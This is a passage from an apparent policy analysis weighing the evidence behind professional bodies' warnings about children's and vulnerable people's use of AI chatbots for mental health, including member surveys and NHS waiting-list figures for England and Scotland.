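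The workshop's organisers overlapped with the American psychologists' panel, though readers may take the workshop as independent support for the psychologists. Mondai names Caroline Figueroa as one of the workshop's three organisers, and she had sat on the panel for the November advisory. There is nothing wrong with inviting the same expert twice in a small field, but a later panel that treated the two documents as independent evidence for concern would count her opinion twice.

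### Members' opinions and waiting lists

Other bodies have relied on what their members believe. The American Psychiatric Association (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 of its members in the United States and Canada and found that 78% supported age restrictions for chatbots and 86% supported evidence-based standards for AI mental health apps. This is good evidence of what psychiatrists would accept, but not of whether an age limit would help. *Briefing Note AI and Mental Health*, from the British counselling society NCPS, states flatly that overusing chatbots diminishes a person's capacity for relationships, although no study has followed people for long enough to show this.

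The Royal College of Psychiatrists made a more modest request and had firmer data to support it. It warned that long waits for treatment in England "could potentially fuel a dangerous reliance on AI chatbots" among children, and asked for free nationwide guidance that families can get quickly. Its figures cover waiting lists, not how many of those children use chatbots or come to harm. They are enough to justify the request, because families need reliable guidance while they wait, whether or not chatbots turn out to be harmful.

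The figures may even understate the problem. Under the health service's rules, a child's wait can officially end with a consultation, advice or directions to another service, so some children may leave the list without being treated.

The college was less careful when one of its officials, Guy Northover, said that publicly available AI tools "don't have the safeguards in place" to make their advice safe for a vulnerable child. Companies have added some safeguards, so it would have been more accurate to say that independent tests still find failures. The college cited no test of any product.

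The college also published figures that researchers could use to test its concern. In England, 289,722 children had waited more than a year by the end of November 2025. In Scotland, which has about a tenth of England's population, only 128 patients had waited that long two months earlier, although the two countries may count waits differently. If long waits push children towards chatbots, children referred for care in England should use them more for emotional support than similar children in Scotland. A survey of both groups could test this within months and would give the college direct evidence for its next warning.
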